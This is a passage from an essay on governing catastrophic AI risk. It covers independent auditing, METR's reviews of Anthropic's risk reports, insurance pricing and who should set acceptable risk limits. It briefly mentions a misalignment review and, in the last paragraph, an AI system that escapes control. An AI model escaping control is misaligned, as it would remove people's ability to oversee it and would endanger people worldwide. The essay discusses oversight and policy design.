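The easiest remedy is to publish the assumptions. A developer could release each step of its risk model, with its range and supporting evidence, and state which inputs would push the estimate over the limit. Critics could then replace a doubtful figure and recalculate. Some inputs would have to stay secret, such as the details of a filter that attackers want to defeat. Since July, Anthropic has had to disclose in general terms when it removes material from a public report, and to share the full version with at least 200 employees. Any of those employees could notice a false assumption, as NASA's engineers might have if they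 had seen the managers' figure.

Independent modellers have less reason to want a low estimate, but that depends on who pays them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies competed for the work. The official US inquiry found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

There is good experimental evidence that changing who pays auditors can make their reports more accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported that pollution was just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a different system on a random group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings.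 These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

An AI regulator could copy the random assignment and the central fund by charging developers a fee and choosing the modellers itself. Rechecking the estimates would be harder than rechecking chimney emissions, because an inspector can't measure the chance of a catastrophe directly. The regulator could instead recheck the inputs, such as how often testers get past a filter. It would also need enough modellers to choose from, and there are currently few outside the companies.

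Outside modellers also lack much of the evidence, which is why some evaluators now work more closely with developers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relying only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or edit their review but removed nothing. In October, Anthropic announced new terms in *An update on independent evaluators*, giving six METR staff access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. For its November review, METR had extensive non-public data and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything.

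METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. But outside review is compulsory only in limited cases. Anthropic must arrange it if a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public report leaves out important information, and the company itself judges whether a model has crossed that threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, though according to thezvi it didn't do so for the August report. Evaluators who work inside a company may also come to share its outlook or be reluctant to risk losing their access.

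A regulator could require two estimates, one from the developer and one from a team whose job is to argue that the model is dangerous. If the estimates were 0.5% and 0.8%, a 1% limit would be easy to apply. If they were 0.01% and 5%, the regulator would know that the developer's figure depended on disputed assumptions, and the two teams could identify which of those mattered most. The teams could also predict common events, such as how many banned accounts will return within a month. The regulator could score those predictions and give more weight to the more accurate team, at least on common harms. But the team paid to find danger would tend to overestimate the risk.

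Insurers differ from all these reviewers because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Suppose an insurer charges $30 million a year and agrees to pay $1 billion if an AI-assisted attack does more than $10 billion in damage. If it sets premiums at twice the expected payout to cover its costs and the danger of a huge loss, it must think the chance of such an attack is about 1.5% a year. A regulator could ask several insurers to price the same scenario and compare the probabilities implied by their prices with the developer's estimate.

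The price would be less informative for the worst disasters. An insurer with $5 billion in assets loses at most $5 billion, whether the damage is $10 billion or $10 trillion, so it has no financial reason to distinguish between them. An insurer could also face many claims at once, because one flaw in a popular model would affect every company that used it. In late 2025, several American insurers sought permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Their reluctance is a reason for concern, though it may come more from not knowing the size of the risk than from believing it is high.

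*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers pay the government a fee for covering catastrophes that private insurers can't, with the fee based on experts' estimates of the risk. Governments play a similar role in nuclear power, where they require reactor operators to carry private insurance and contribute to a shared fund, and limit the operators' total liability. Under Trout's proposal, a developer would pay more whenever its estimated risk rose, not only when it crossed a limit. But the fee would still depend on expert judgement, without a private insurer's own money at stake.

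### Who sets the acceptable level?

Even a perfect estimate wouldn't show how much risk to accept. The Oxford memo defines each boundary as an X% chance of Y harm, but doesn't set X or Y. In *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), a US National Research Council committee recommended clearly separating the assessment of a risk from the decision about what to do, so that the preferred decision would not influence the assessment. At AI companies, the same organisation does both. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally make the final decisions on whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.

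The main objection is that other people bear most of the risk. Aircraft passengers choose to fly, and the airline's owners lose their aircraft if it crashes. A person who died in an AI-assisted epidemic might never have used the model. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has compared developers to people playing Russian roulette with everyone else's lives without permission. He has suggested that an acceptable chance of human extinction might be around one in 100 million a year. Some AI executives' public estimates of the danger are many thousands of times higher.

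Developers' technical knowledge is a reason to involve them in estimating risk, but not to let them choose how many deaths are tolerable. Koessler and colleagues treat setting risk thresholds as a matter of values as well as evidence. Developers can't always wait for a legislature before making decisions, and they may accept stricter limits than a government would. But Anthropic, itself a developer, thinks the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are good enough.

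Elected governments have a better claim to set the limit, and they have done so for other technologies. After the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission spent several years discussing how safe reactors should be. It published draft goals, tested them for two years and adopted a final version in 1986. Politicians may find it harder to announce an acceptable chance of an AI catastrophe, since voters could hear any figure above zero as permission to kill people. Governments aren't neutral either, because they want the economic and military benefits of AI. But a regulator could at least publish its proposed limit and reasons before a particular model was waiting for approval, so that citizens could object.

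A national limit would still leave out people in other countries, who would be exposed to an engineered epidemic or an AI system that escaped control. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would become intolerable, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". Twenty-seven countries and the EU also agreed there to work on shared thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but that summit ended without any.
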